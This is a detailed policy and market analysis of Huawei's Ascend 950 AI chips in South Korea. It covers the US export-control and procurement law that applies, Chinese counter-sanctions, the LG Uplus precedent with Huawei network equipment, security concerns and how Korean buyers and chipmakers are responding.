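Renting from Huawei Cloud carries one risk that a SuperPod owner can avoid. If the customer uploads chip designs or other technology subject to the EAR to servers that Huawei operates, BIS could treat the upload as an unlicensed export to Huawei. The customer can reduce the risk by keeping such files off the service.

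### A Korean supplier to the US government

Companies that sell directly to the US government face a separate restriction, Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. One part stops federal agencies from buying certain Huawei equipment. Another, in force since August 2020, stops them from contracting with a company that uses such equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system. This second part applies even if the company uses the equipment only for work unrelated to the contract. A Korean shipyard that repairs US Navy vessels could therefore be barred from that work because of a Huawei system in its design office.

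The legal risk depends on whether the hardware is "telecommunications equipment", a term Congress used for Huawei's products but did not define. A single Atlas 350 card, which does arithmetic inside a server, is hard to describe that way. A SuperPod is more arguable because it includes a large internal network and, in China Mobile's order, Ethernet switches. The law exempts equipment that cannot route user data or read its contents, but a system that processes a company's documents and customer requests may not qualify.

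Section 889 itself imposes no fines. A supplier that uses covered equipment can lose its contract or become ineligible for new ones, and one that falsely certifies that it uses none can face triple damages under the False Claims Act. No public case concerns Ascend chips. The restriction on a contractor's own use applies to the company that holds the government contract and not automatically to its subcontractors. A Korean company that makes parts for an American defence contractor is therefore less directly exposed, though its customer may still require it to certify that it uses no covered equipment.

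A company could avoid Section 889 and still break the export rules, because General Prohibition 10 does not depend on whether a product is telecommunications equipment.

Suppliers also face newer restrictions on components. From December 2027, Section 5949 of the US defence act for 2023 will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC or CXMT, the likely makers of the Ascend 950's processor and memory. According to the Korean news outlet Edaily's *美, 화웨이 칩 탑재 기기 판매 차단* (2026), the United States blocked two electronic devices containing Huawei chips from its market in October 2026, the first use of a measure that covers components as well as finished Chinese products. Both restrictions apply to what a company sells to Americans, not to the computers it runs in Korea.

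### How strong the US case would be

A Korean company's first defence is that BIS issued guidance rather than a rule. Guidance explains how an agency reads existing law and cannot create a new offence. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) describes the approach as relying on the threat of enforcement to get companies to do stricter checks voluntarily. If BIS brought a case, it would still have to show that the chip was subject to the EAR, that its production involved a violation, and that the company knew.

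This defence is weaker than it sounds. General Prohibition 10 and the foreign direct product rule are both binding regulations, so BIS doesn't need the guidance to bring a case. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the usual requirements for public consultation and court review, which makes it hard to challenge BIS's interpretation before it imposes a penalty. Most companies would settle, as Bosch did, rather than risk a denial order.

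Lawyers largely agree that the guidance restricts buying and using the chips. Crowell & Moring says it amounts to a prohibition for both US and non-US companies. Freshfields' *BIS guidance targets PRC advanced computing integrated circuits* concludes that it effectively requires a licence for any use or transaction. Lichtenbaum's doubts concern related activities. A company that supplies a part for an Ascend server arguably neither uses nor services the chip, and BIS has not published a legal argument to the contrary.

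Proving knowledge is a more serious difficulty. BIS has a precedent from after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when it published a list of planes that had apparently flown to Russia or Belarus in violation of the EAR, so that anyone who serviced them could no longer plead ignorance. But that list identified individual aircraft, whereas the guidance covers a whole category of chips on the basis of probability. A Korean buyer could also point out that BIS has had more than a year to add the Ascend 950 and apparently has not.

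BIS would answer that the buyer could calculate the chip's score from Huawei's own specifications, and that the law requires only awareness of a high probability. That argument would probably be enough against a large company with export lawyers, but the case would be harder to make against a small software firm that had rented a few chips through a reseller.

The chip's production might also be lawful. Huawei could in principle move to factories that use only Chinese equipment and software, and then the foreign direct product rule would not apply. But no Ascend 950 is known to come from such a factory, and a single American-derived testing machine could bring the chip back under the rule. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that a quarter of the 950DTs made in 2026 use smuggled foreign memory, and a buyer who knew this would face a second possible violation.

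BIS's limited resources make enforcement less likely. Its head of enforcement told Congress in February 2026 that violators exploit the agency's small staff and that its fines are too low to deter them (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026). BIS could easily miss a few cards in a Korean server room, though not a SuperPod that Huawei used as a showcase.

### Chinese and Korean law

China objected to the guidance within days. *US curbs on Chinese chips slammed* (Zhong, 2025) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called the measure unilateral bullying on 15 May 2025. After BIS softened its press release, the ministry said the guidance was still discriminatory and distorted the market, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The ministry also argued that the guidance violated what the two governments had agreed at trade talks in Geneva that month.

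On 21 May the ministry said that anyone who implemented the US measures, or helped to, could be violating China's anti-foreign sanctions law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance on Huawei* (2025). The law gives Beijing broad discretion to penalise companies for obeying foreign restrictions against China, and lets Chinese companies sue for damages. The threat is most serious for Korean groups with factories, customers or staff in China.

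A Korean company can avoid both risks more easily than the two governments' statements suggest. Chinese law does not oblige it to buy Huawei's chips, and it may decline them because they use too much power or need new software. It runs a risk under Chinese law if it tells Huawei in writing that it is dropping the purchase because of the BIS guidance, or cancels a signed contract for that reason. Never ordering the chips is therefore safer than ordering them and then withdrawing. No public case shows China punishing a company for following the guidance.

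Korean law seems to let private buyers choose Huawei's chips. The Foreign Trade Act controls exports of strategic goods and does not prohibit imports of accelerators from China. Imported computing equipment must meet Korean standards for electrical safety and radio interference, whoever makes it. Public institutions have less freedom, because the National Intelligence Service sets security requirements for their networks and equipment. A company that sends sensitive data to a foreign cloud must also comply with Korean rules on personal information and on technology the government has designated as nationally important.

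A purchase that is legal in Korea can still violate the EAR. Korea has no general law like the European Union's blocking statute, which forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, so a Korean company could not tell BIS that Korean law required the purchase.

### What could change the legal risk

Bills in Congress would raise the penalties but would not settle whether using an Ascend 950 is illegal. The ECRA Penalty Increase Act would raise the basic civil maximum to $1.2 million per violation, and the alternative maximum from twice the transaction's value to four times, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). For an $87 million SuperPod, the maximum would rise from $174 million to $348 million. The Senate version has support from both parties, according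 to the Office of Senator John Kennedy's *Kennedy, Kim introduce bipartisan bill to strengthen penalties for illegal exports*. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

A US criminal case against Huawei could have a more direct effect. On 24 November 2026, the same day Winston Jiang told the Seoul meeting that sales were under way, a federal jury convicted Huawei on most charges of deceiving banks about its business in Iran and stealing American companies' trade secrets. 김민정 (2026) reported the verdict in *美 배심원단, 화웨이에 유죄 평결* for the Korean news site Newspim. The Commerce Department can deny a company's export privileges for up to ten years after convictions for certain crimes, including sanctions violations and some conspiracies. Huawei already needs licences for most of what such an order would block. The order's wording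 would determine whether it also stopped Koreans from buying Huawei's Chinese-made chips.

BIS could quickly remove most of the uncertainty by adding the Ascend 950 to its list. If a Korean company signs a contract now, the contract should therefore specify who bears the loss if BIS does so before delivery, and whether the company can cancel without citing US law.

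## How the US alliance and trade with China shape Korean decisions on Huawei

South Korea has no general ban on Huawei, and its recent technology agreements with the United States do not introduce one. Korean governments have usually let companies decide what to buy, while keeping Chinese equipment away from sensitive military sites. Under that approach, the mobile operator LG Uplus has used Huawei's network equipment since 2013, despite American objections. An Ascend system would be harder to defend, because US rules now cover the use of the chips and limits based on location do not suit a data centre. No government appears to have taken a public position on the Korean launch.

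### LG Uplus and the 4G network

LG Uplus, Korea's third-largest mobile operator, added Huawei to its 4G suppliers in October 2013 to increase competition among them, according to BusinessTech's *Huawei, South Korea deal raises security concerns* (2013). The Korean government acknowledged that the deal raised security concerns but had no immediate plan to investigate them.

The US government was more worried, because about 28,000 American soldiers were stationed in South Korea. Dianne Feinstein and Robert Menendez, the chairs of two Senate committees, wrote to the Obama administration that secure telecoms networks were critical to the alliance, SecurityWeek reported. Vice President Joe Biden reportedly raised the deal with South Korea's prime minister that December, according to the trade news site Mobile World Live.

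In a statement of 9 December (LG, 2013), LG Uplus tried to answer the objection by promising that an internationally recognised body would certify the security of Huawei's equipment, and that Huawei would give inspectors access to the necessary technical material in a secure laboratory. The company also pointed out that Huawei had exported the same equipment to Britain.

The US and South Korean governments agreed to limit how Huawei equipment was used. Unnamed US officials told the Wall Street Journal in February 2014 that sensitive Korean government communications would not pass through the equipment, and that it would not be used at US bases in Korea or connected to them (article reposted by the blog Strategic Study India, 2014). Korea's presidential office, defence ministry, communications ministry and spy agency all declined to comment, and no written agreement seems to be public.

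The Washington Free Beacon's *Wireless Threat* (2014) gave a rival account the same day, reporting that Barack Obama and Secretary of State John Kerry were not strongly opposing the deal. Media Matters' *Obama Administration Already Fixed The Cybersecurity Threat* (2014) replied that the separate networks had already dealt with the problem. Both accounts could be true, since Washington had less reason to oppose the deal once it had obtained the limits.

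### What happened when 5G came

LG Uplus chose Huawei again for 5G, the only Korean operator to do so. In June 2019 the US ambassador, Harry Harris, urged Korean companies to pick a trustworthy supplier. *Presidential official plays down security concerns about Huawei equipment* (Lim, 2019) reports that a senior official in President Moon Jae-in's office answered that 5G was "clearly separated" from military and security networks. Lim added that Chinese equipment had been kept out of areas near US camps, which suggests the 2014 limits were still being observed.

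A year later, Robert Strayer, a deputy assistant secretary at the US State Department, publicly urged "companies like LG Uplus" to move to trusted suppliers. He also said the United States would offer no incentives for switching, according to Baek's *US State Department Urges Replacement of Huawei Equipment, Mentions LGU+*.

According to Joselgina in *'Keep or Drop?' LG Uplus Caught in Huawei Dilemma*, Huawei had supplied about 30% of the equipment for LG Uplus's main 5G band, reportedly at prices about 30% below competitors', and replacing equipment could have cost trillions of won. LG Uplus replied to Strayer that Huawei had proven its equipment's security, as DT Next's *Huawei’s 5G equipment is safe* (2020) reported.

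The Korean government stayed out of the argument. The science minister, Choi Ki-young, told parliament that "the company will make its own judgment" (Cho, *Minister of Science and ICT*), and Korean officials gave the Americans the same answer at economic talks that October. The State Department wanted Korea to join its Clean Network, a group of more than 40 countries that had agreed to avoid suppliers such as Huawei (The Asia Business Daily, *US Pressure on South Korea to Exclude Huawei*), but Korea did not join.

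The 4G decision had also made it harder to drop Huawei later. Korean operators launched 5G as non-standalone networks, in which a phone relies on the 4G network to set up its 5G connection, so it helps if the same company made both sets of equipment. 안 and 서 (2026) reported in *PHP 취약점부터 5G·AIDC까지⋯과방위, ICT 현안 집중 점검* that some operators still used this setup in October 2026, and the government has required them to introduce standalone 5G by the end of the year. The switch should make it somewhat easier for LG Uplus to change suppliers.

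It is unclear how much Huawei equipment LG Uplus runs today. In 2024, the operator bought an estimated 86.1 billion won of Huawei products, 15% less than the year before. These purchases made up 41% of Huawei Korea's revenue, according to fnnews' *U.S. expands sweeping controls to Huawei subsidiaries* (2026). When Winston Jiang called Huawei a major supplier of 5G base stations in Seoul in November 2026, he did not name the operator, but it was almost certainly LG Uplus.

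### How far the precedent applies to AI systems

The LG Uplus case shows that a large Korean company can buy from Huawei, ignore public criticism from Washington and keep the equipment for more than a decade. LG Uplus is not known to have suffered any American penalty, and the Korean government never forced it to choose sides.

Few Korean customers followed LG Uplus in buying from Huawei. Neither of the two larger mobile operators bought Huawei's 5G equipment, and at the end of 2024 LG Uplus was believed to be the only customer providing more than a tenth of Huawei Korea's revenue. If AI systems sell the same way, Huawei will find one or two determined buyers and few others. Even one sale would matter to the Korean subsidiary, because a 1,024-chip SuperPod would bring in about 117 billion won at the apparent Chinese price, more than LG Uplus spent with Huawei in all of 2024.

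A Korean buyer of Huawei's AI chips faces more legal risk than LG Uplus did when it first bought from Huawei. Huawei was not on the US Entity List then, and Strayer could only urge LG Uplus to stop. The US export control office now treats the use of advanced Chinese AI chips as a probable violation, so a US official who objects to a SuperPod can threaten legal action.

The 2014 compromise is also hard to copy. A base station serves the area around it, so an operator can keep Huawei's equipment away from a military camp by choosing another supplier for the nearby masts. But a data centre in Busan can process documents from anywhere in the country. An equivalent limit would have to restrict whose data the system may process, for example by excluding the armed forces, government agencies and defence contractors. The owner would have to enforce it for every customer and every program, and outsiders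 could not check compliance from the location of the equipment.

A company buying an Ascend cluster would be less tied to Huawei than LG Uplus, which was building a national network that had to work with its existing equipment for years. The company can give the cluster a single job, such as answering customers' questions, and move that job to other chips if the politics change. It would lose much of the purchase price but would not have to rebuild its other systems.

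### What Korea has agreed with the United States

Korea did not join the Clean Network in 2020, but it has since agreed to broader cooperation on technology. The main documents date from the second half of 2025, after Lee Jae-myung became president.

| Text | Date | What it involves for Korea |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | July 2025 | No commitment; a US presidential order that helps American companies sell complete AI systems abroad |
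| Technology Prosperity Deal | October 2025 | Cooperation on AI exports, standards, research security and the protection of sensitive technology |
| Joint fact sheet on the Trump–Lee summit | November 2025 | Closer alignment on economic security, including investment screening and responses to other countries' unfair trade practices |
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | Cooperation on secure supply chains for minerals, chips and AI infrastructure, and fewer risky dependencies |

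None of these texts bars Korean companies from buying Huawei's chips. The Technology Prosperity Deal is a memorandum about what the two governments intend to do, and Pax Silica is a political declaration without penalties.

American officials can still cite the texts. Pax Silica is based on the idea that partners should rely on trusted suppliers for the technology behind AI, and Washington does not regard Huawei as one. It would be awkward for Seoul to promote secure AI supply chains abroad while a government-backed data centre at home ran on Ascend chips. The argument is much weaker against a private company, which is not party to the Korean government's commitments.

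The American AI Exports Program could affect Huawei's sales more directly by strengthening its competitors. It supports packages of chips, servers, models, security and applications, with help from US government lenders. Huawei's SuperPod is also a complete system, so a Korean company that wants everything from one supplier could receive a subsidised American offer. The order that created the programme is addressed to American agencies and companies and does not require foreign customers to remove Chinese equipment, though individual contracts or export licences could.

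Other US allies have gone further. In January 2026 the European Commission presented legislation that would make it mandatory to exclude Huawei from telecoms networks, fnnews reported. Korea has adopted nothing similar for telecoms or AI.

### China's leverage and the memory of THAAD

Korean governments have avoided a ban partly because they expect China to retaliate. In 2016 Seoul agreed to host THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles. China objected that the system's radar could see into its territory. In 2017 Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to Korea, and Chinese authorities closed dozens of shops belonging to Lotte, the Korean group that had provided the land for the site.

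The tourism boycott alone reportedly cost Korea $5.1 billion, according to *South Korea's Growing 5G Dilemma*, a 2020 analysis by the American think tank CSIS. Beijing never formally announced most of the measures, which made them hard to challenge under trade law.

CSIS reported that Chinese planning officials allegedly warned Samsung and SK Hynix in June 2019 against blocking trade with Huawei. A former Korean science minister, You Young-min, argued that South Korea should not even discuss Huawei's security because China was sensitive about it.

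The THAAD case is more relevant to a government ban than to a company's purchasing decision. China was punishing a decision by the Korean state, and Lotte suffered because it had helped carry that decision out. A company that simply prefers Nvidia gives Beijing nothing comparable to punish. Leaving the choice to companies therefore spares the government from having to defend a ban to Beijing or a purchase to Washington.

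China can still punish individual companies that it thinks have helped the United States. In October 2025 it sanctioned five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a Korean shipbuilder, for assisting a US investigation of Chinese shipping. It suspended the sanctions for a year the following month, after a truce with Washington. A Korean company that publicly rejected Huawei on American advice would have some reason to fear similar treatment.

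China has less trade leverage over Korea than it had during the first dispute over 5G. In 2018, 27% of Korea's exports went to China and 12% to the United States, according to CSIS. In 2025, the shares were about 18% and 17%, according to Korean trade figures. Huawei is also a much less important customer than it was. It accounted for 17% of Korea's exports of electronic parts to China in 2019, but US rules cut off most of its chip purchases from Samsung and SK Hynix in September 2020.

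### Samsung and SK Hynix

Samsung and SK Hynix have more to lose than almost any other Korean companies, because their memory factories in China depend on American equipment. By common industry estimates, those factories make a third or more of Samsung's flash memory and of SK Hynix's DRAM, the working memory used in computers.

For several years, a standing US authorisation let both companies send American tools to their Chinese plants without applying for each shipment. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the authorisation at the end of the year, then approved shipments for 2026 under a yearly arrangement. If that arrangement continues, the two companies will need US approval every year. No published condition links the approvals to purchases of Huawei's AI chips, but the companies have a strong reason to avoid antagonising the US government by buying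 a few of them.

*'Honey trap': Nvidia spy scandal puts Korea on alert* (Kang, 2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix together hold more than 80% of the market for high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia is the most important buyer, but AMD and Google also need this memory for their accelerators. Samsung and SK Hynix can therefore gain from competition against Nvidia if the competitor buys Korean memory, but US controls prevent them from selling it to Huawei.

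Huawei's orders help pay for the expansion of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker that wants to catch up with Samsung and SK Hynix. CXMT's growth is a sensitive subject in Korea, where prosecutors charged ten people in December 2025 over the alleged leak of Samsung's memory technology to the company. While memory is scarce, Samsung and SK Hynix can sell all they make, so one Ascend cluster in Korea would barely affect their sales. It would hurt them later if CXMT used the revenue to become a serious exporter.

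China's leverage over the two companies is also limited. Beijing could obstruct their factories with inspections or delays, but that would hurt Chinese electronics makers that need the factories' memory, especially during the shortage.

SK Hynix is indirectly connected to the Ascend launch through SK Shieldus, a former SK group company and one of Huawei's two reported distributors. When the Swedish investment firm EQT bought control of SK Shieldus in 2023, SK Square, SK Hynix's largest shareholder, kept about a third of the shares. This gives SK Hynix no role in the sales, but American customers and officials who see the SK name on a Huawei contract could ask questions.

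### What governments have said about the launch

The Korean, US and Chinese governments do not appear to have commented publicly on the Ascend launch between ETNews's report in July 2026 and early December. The Korean government has neither welcomed nor discouraged it. US officials have warned about Huawei's AI chips but do not seem to have named Korea, and the Chinese government does not seem to have promoted the sale or threatened anyone over it. Officials may have discussed it privately, as they did with LG Uplus in 2013.

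Korean lawmakers had an opportunity to discuss Huawei on 23 October, when a parliamentary committee questioned the science ministry about AI data centres and cybersecurity. 안 and 서's account of the hearing does not mention the company. Members asked about tax relief, electricity rules and allegations that LG Uplus had concealed a hacking incident, which the account does not connect with Huawei's equipment.

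The government's goal, discussed at the hearing, is 8.4 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2029, with 550 trillion won of private investment. The target gives ministers a reason not to exclude a supplier unnecessarily, but one 1,024-chip Huawei SuperPod would contribute almost nothing to it, since the system needs about 2.1 megawatts, or 0.025% of the planned capacity.

The most relevant earlier statement from parliament came in October 2025, when Kim Jang-gyeom, a lawmaker from the conservative People Power Party, asked the science ministry to consider phasing out Huawei's telecoms network equipment, fnnews reported. In the United States, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House committee on competition with China called in March 2026 for sanctions on Futurewei, Huawei's American research subsidiary. Their letter did not concern Korea, but it shows that hostility to Huawei in Congress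 is still bipartisan.

Korea's armed forces have become more cautious about connected equipment. *‘China phobia’ spreads from Huawei to the military* (Kim, 2026) described a dispute in October after about 16% of the Army's video-conferencing equipment turned out to be Chinese. According to *Korea puts brakes on connected cars at military bases* (Hwang, 2026), the defence ministry will restrict internet-connected cars at military bases and other defence facilities from January 2027. Neither case involves AI servers, but the car restrictions resemble the treatment of Huawei's base stations, as both set limits at sensitive sites without a national ban. If Seoul ever restricts Ascend systems, rules for military and government data would fit this pattern better than a ban on private purchases.

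### Which security concerns have evidence

Security worries about a Huawei AI system involve different risks, though they are often treated as one objection. The evidence is strongest for an interruption of supply and for dependence on Huawei's engineers, and weakest for deliberate spying through the chips.

**Remote access.** Most AI servers contain a small separate computer that lets administrators restart the machine, replace its firmware and monitor it remotely. An attacker who controls this computer can often bypass the main system's protections. Servers in general carry this risk. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in management software from AMI, an American company that supplies many server makers. No public evidence shows that Huawei has built a back door into an Ascend system. Chinese regulators raised the same concern about American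 hardware in July 2025, when they summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any, and the regulators published no proof.

Careless programming may be a more likely problem than a deliberate back door. LG Uplus had relied on Britain's experience with Huawei in 2013. In 2019, the board overseeing the British centre that inspected Huawei's telecoms products reported serious faults in Huawei's software engineering. Britain's cybersecurity agency did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because US sanctions had made Huawei's future supply of chips less trustworthy. The board's findings are a reason to inspect Ascend software closely, but they concern base stations and similar equipment and do not show that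 Ascend software has the same faults.

**Maintenance.** Customers of a complex new system need its maker's help. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Huawei had sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices to help it train a model on Ascend chips. DeepSeek has some of the best engineers in the field, so an ordinary Korean company would probably need at least as much help. A Huawei engineer with administrator rights could copy a trained model or install altered software, though there is no public case of one doing so.

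No allegation that an Ascend system secretly sent data to China seems to have become public. The closest allegation involves the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China built and Huawei helped to equip. The French newspaper Le Monde reported in 2018 that the building's servers had sent data to Shanghai every night for years. China and Huawei denied it, and nobody has publicly established what part, if any, Huawei's equipment played. The owner of an Ascend cluster can greatly reduce the risk by keeping it off the internet and checking every update before installing it, but a customer of Huawei's cloud cannot do either.

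China has withheld goods that other countries needed, sometimes when it had no dispute with the countries affected. In 2021 it restricted urea exports to protect its own farmers, and Korea nearly ran out of the fluid that its diesel lorries need. In October 2025, during a dispute with the Dutch government, Beijing blocked exports of chips that Nexperia, a Dutch company, packages in China, and carmakers had to cut production. Huawei has said that Chinese customers come first for Ascend chips, so a Korean owner could be left without spare parts even if China and Korea were on good terms.

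An Ascend cluster would keep running after a cut-off, but it would slowly lose capacity. At one failure per chip every ten years, the rate assumed earlier, a 1,024-chip system would have about 100 failures a year. If every failure required a new part, the owner would lose about a tenth of the system in the first year. A stock of spare boards in Korea would delay this loss, but the owner would still lack software for new AI models, and might need that sooner than replacement hardware.

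## How Korean buyers and chipmakers have responded

By early December 2026, no Korean company or public body had publicly said it had bought, tested or rejected an Ascend 950. The largest buyers have already committed to Nvidia, and the government is buying Nvidia chips for many of the companies that can't afford their own. Rebellions, a leading Korean start-up, has agreed to connect its next chip to Nvidia's systems. Huawei may still win a few Korean sales, but its offer gives buyers little bargaining power while Nvidia's chips are scarce.

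### No named customer

In December 2025, 남궁 reported that Huawei Korea was discussing Ascend clusters with several Korean companies. A year later, none of them has publicly identified itself. Neither reported distributor, SK Shieldus or Hansol PNS, appears to have announced an order, and no Korean organization is known to have issued a tender for Ascend hardware. The lack of public refusals means little, because a company that turned Huawei down on American advice would have good reason to keep quiet.

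When Huawei exhibited at AI Festa, a trade fair in Seoul, in October 2026, its staff described a Chinese user rather than a Korean one, 박 (2026) reported in *슈퍼팟 1천세트 깔았다…화웨이 ‘AI 풀스택’의 힘*. Ruijin Hospital had used the Atlas 850E, an air-cooled Ascend system, to help identify 19 types of cancer, and 90 hospitals now use it. The example suited the audience because Huawei Korea's existing customers include hospitals, but it is not evidence of Korean demand.

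방 reports that the following month Winston Jiang spoke of meaningful progress in Korea this year involving Naver, the country's largest internet company. He was talking about smart devices, which Huawei officially began selling to Korean consumers in 2026, not AI chips.

Huawei could also sell more AI equipment in Korea without selling any accelerators. At the fair it promoted storage that keeps records of earlier conversations so that a model does not have to reprocess them. Huawei says this cuts the wait for the first word of an answer from 58 seconds to 3.8, according to 박. LG and Samsung already use its storage and could buy more without adopting Ascend chips. Rising "AI infrastructure" sales in Korea would therefore not show that the Ascend 950 had found customers.

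### The 260,000 Nvidia chips

In October 2025, Nvidia announced plans to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government and four companies. The government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai would each get up to 50,000, and Naver 60,000. The Korean news agency Yonhap put the value at up to 14 trillion won, according to 新浪网's *英伟达将为韩国供应26万块GPU 与三星电子、SK集团等巨头合作AI* (2026). That is about 54 million won ($40,000) per chip.

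The total of 260,000 chips describes plans, not machines in use. About 81% of it is purchases that companies announced themselves, according to findings from the lawmaker Choi Hyung-du reported in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"* (한, 2026). The government counts its own chips as secured once it has signed a contract or placed an order, even if they have not arrived. No published figure shows how many of the 260,000 are running.

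In June 2026 the South Korean government chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group to buy and operate 9,704 Nvidia GPUs in a project worth about 2 trillion won, according to 김's *정부, 엔비디아 GPU 9704장 확보…이달 구매 발주 진행* (2026). By late November the year's purchases were arriving, including Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. 이데일리's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) puts them at about 19,000 chips, measured in B200 equivalents. Both figures are probably for the same purchase, with each newer chip counted as more than one B200.

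The government planned to order in June, so some chips arrived within about five months. Smaller customers may wait longer, and no reliable figure for private Korean buyers is public. Still, five months is much shorter than the year's delay that would make an early SuperPod attractive despite its higher cost.

The project's budget of two trillion won works out to about 206 million won ($153,000) for each of its 9,704 GPUs, or about 105 million won ($78,000) for each of 19,000 B200 equivalents. This should cover servers, networks and installation as well as chips. China Mobile appears to be paying about $85,000 per Ascend card for complete systems. If both estimates are right, the Korean government is paying less for a B200's worth of computing than China Mobile pays for a 950DT, which produced less than half as much text in DeepSeek's test at 64 users per chip.

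Huawei could not replace an order of this size. If each 950DT does 47% as much work as a B200, as in that test, matching 19,000 B200s would take about 40,000 950DTs. Those would fill about 40 SuperPods of 1,024 chips each and use 13% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Matching 260,000 B200s would take about 550,000 950DTs, far more than the expected output for the year.

Nvidia's deliveries to Korea could still be delayed. At an Nvidia event in Seoul on 9 November, a reporter asked whether a US congressional inquiry into Jensen Huang might affect the schedule for the 260,000 GPUs. Nvidia declined to answer, saying the question did not concern the event (안, 박 and 권, 2026, *SKT "한국서 가장 싼 AI 토큰 생산"…리벨리온 "토큰 수출국 목표"*). A long interruption would help Huawei more than any price cut, because Korean companies would have to choose between an Ascend system and none.

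### What would stop each kind of buyer

Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver can most easily afford a SuperPod, but they are among the buyers least likely to want one. Samsung plans to use its Nvidia chips in semiconductor manufacturing, and Hyundai wants them for self-driving cars and robots. Both plans also rely on Nvidia's simulation software, so a company that switched would have to replace those programs and retrain the people who use them. Samsung and SK also need American approval for equipment at their Chinese factories.

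Telecom and cloud companies have a more obvious use for cheap accelerators because they rent them out. But they have to offer what their customers want, and most customers' programs run on CUDA. SK Telecom, Korea's largest mobile operator, has rented out capacity on a cluster of more than 1,000 B200s since August 2025. In June 2026 it announced a far larger AI cloud with Nvidia, and it plans to open the first site in 2027 (서, 2026, *英 텔레콤TV, SKT AI 팩토리 주목…"국가 AI 인프라 백본 역할"*).

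SK Telecom's chief technology officer, Jung Suk-geun, listed the company's concerns as getting large amounts of power, land, lower lifetime costs, new services and customers. A cheaper chip would help with cost, but Huawei's Atlas 950 uses more electricity than Nvidia's racks for the same work. An operator that builds capacity before it has customers may never recover its investment, and Ascend capacity would be harder to fill because each new tenant would have to adapt its software and accept the risk under US export rules.

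LG Uplus has not announced any interest in the Ascend 950, though it has used Huawei's network equipment since 2013 and may seem the most natural telecom buyer. Another part of the LG group has already chosen a Korean inference chip.

Universities need hardware that runs other researchers' code, most of which is written for Nvidia chips. They could still help Huawei by testing its chip, because local buyers would learn more from a Korean university's independent results than from Huawei's comparison with the H20. A laboratory that only measured the chip could probably rely on the US exception for technical evaluation. No university has announced such a test.

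Smaller AI companies most resemble the customer Huawei describes. 메트로신문's *GPU 1만장 시대 열리지만…AI 기업들 "비용 부담은 여전"* (2026) reports that, after the government announced its June purchase, these companies said the cost of using GPUs and access to them mattered more than how many the country had acquired. But they are poorly equipped to use an Ascend system, because a company with ten engineers cannot spare several to rewrite software and probably has no export lawyer. If Huawei Cloud is open to Korean customers, renting from it would avoid the purchase price but not the software work.

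The government is competing for the same companies, and a start-up that receives subsidised Nvidia computing has little reason to learn Huawei's CANN software. In 2027 the government will make 16,832 advanced GPUs available to the Korean AI industry and introduce services on Nvidia's B300 and Vera Rubin, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분*. It also plans to reassign chips that recipients hardly use. Some of the shortage therefore comes from how chips are distributed, which the government can improve without a new supplier.

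### Whether public money favours Korean chips

The government spends mainly on Nvidia hardware while trying to create a market for Korean accelerators, and nothing in its plans helps Huawei. 최 (2026) reported in *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고* that foreign companies could bid for the 2026 GPU project but not the 2025 one. The change applied to companies that would buy and run the chips, so it did not make Nvidia and Huawei compete for the project. All three winners were Korean.

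Korean chips have a better chance in the government's own services. Officials plan to run civil servants' generative AI and specialised AI agents on Korean NPUs and compare the chips' performance and cost with those of GPUs, according to 한 (2026), in *공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*. This would give a start-up income, a well-known user and feedback from daily work. If the government publishes the comparison, private buyers will also get figures that don't come from a chipmaker.

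The government can push this policy only so far. It once planned for Korean chips to supply half the capacity of a new National AI Computing Center by 2030. Two tenders in 2025 attracted no bidders, and the government dropped the requirement from the third. Companies also objected to other terms, but the episode suggests that a strict quota can drive away the investors a project needs.

Korea also has a general scheme that lets public bodies buy designated innovative products without a competitive tender, which can help a young company win its first orders. Huawei would find it hard to complain of unequal treatment in public tenders, because China has not joined the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement and Korea has no duty under it to open government contracts to Chinese suppliers. Security reviews by the National Intelligence Service would also be an obstacle to Huawei's sales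 to public bodies.

### How the Korean chips compare with the 950PR

Rebellions and FuriosaAI design accelerators for inference. Rebellions' main product is the Rebel100, which Samsung manufactures. FuriosaAI's is RNGD (pronounced "renegade"), which TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. The table compares the companies' published figures for these chips with those for Huawei's Atlas 350 card. Arithmetic rates are in trillions of operations per second.

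| Accelerator | FP16 | FP8 | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, on the Atlas 350 card | 425 | 804 | 112 GB | 1.4 TB/s | 600 W |
| Rebellions Rebel100 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 | 144 GB | 4.8 TB/s | about 600 W |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | 256 | 512 | 48 GB | 1.5 TB/s | 180 W |

On paper, the Rebel100 has about 2.5 times the 950PR's FP8 rate and 3.4 times its memory bandwidth, for similar power. It would still lead comfortably if Huawei had delivered the 950PR it announced in 2025. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists that version with 128 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. The Rebel100's peak FP8 rate and memory bandwidth are about the same as those of Nvidia's H200.

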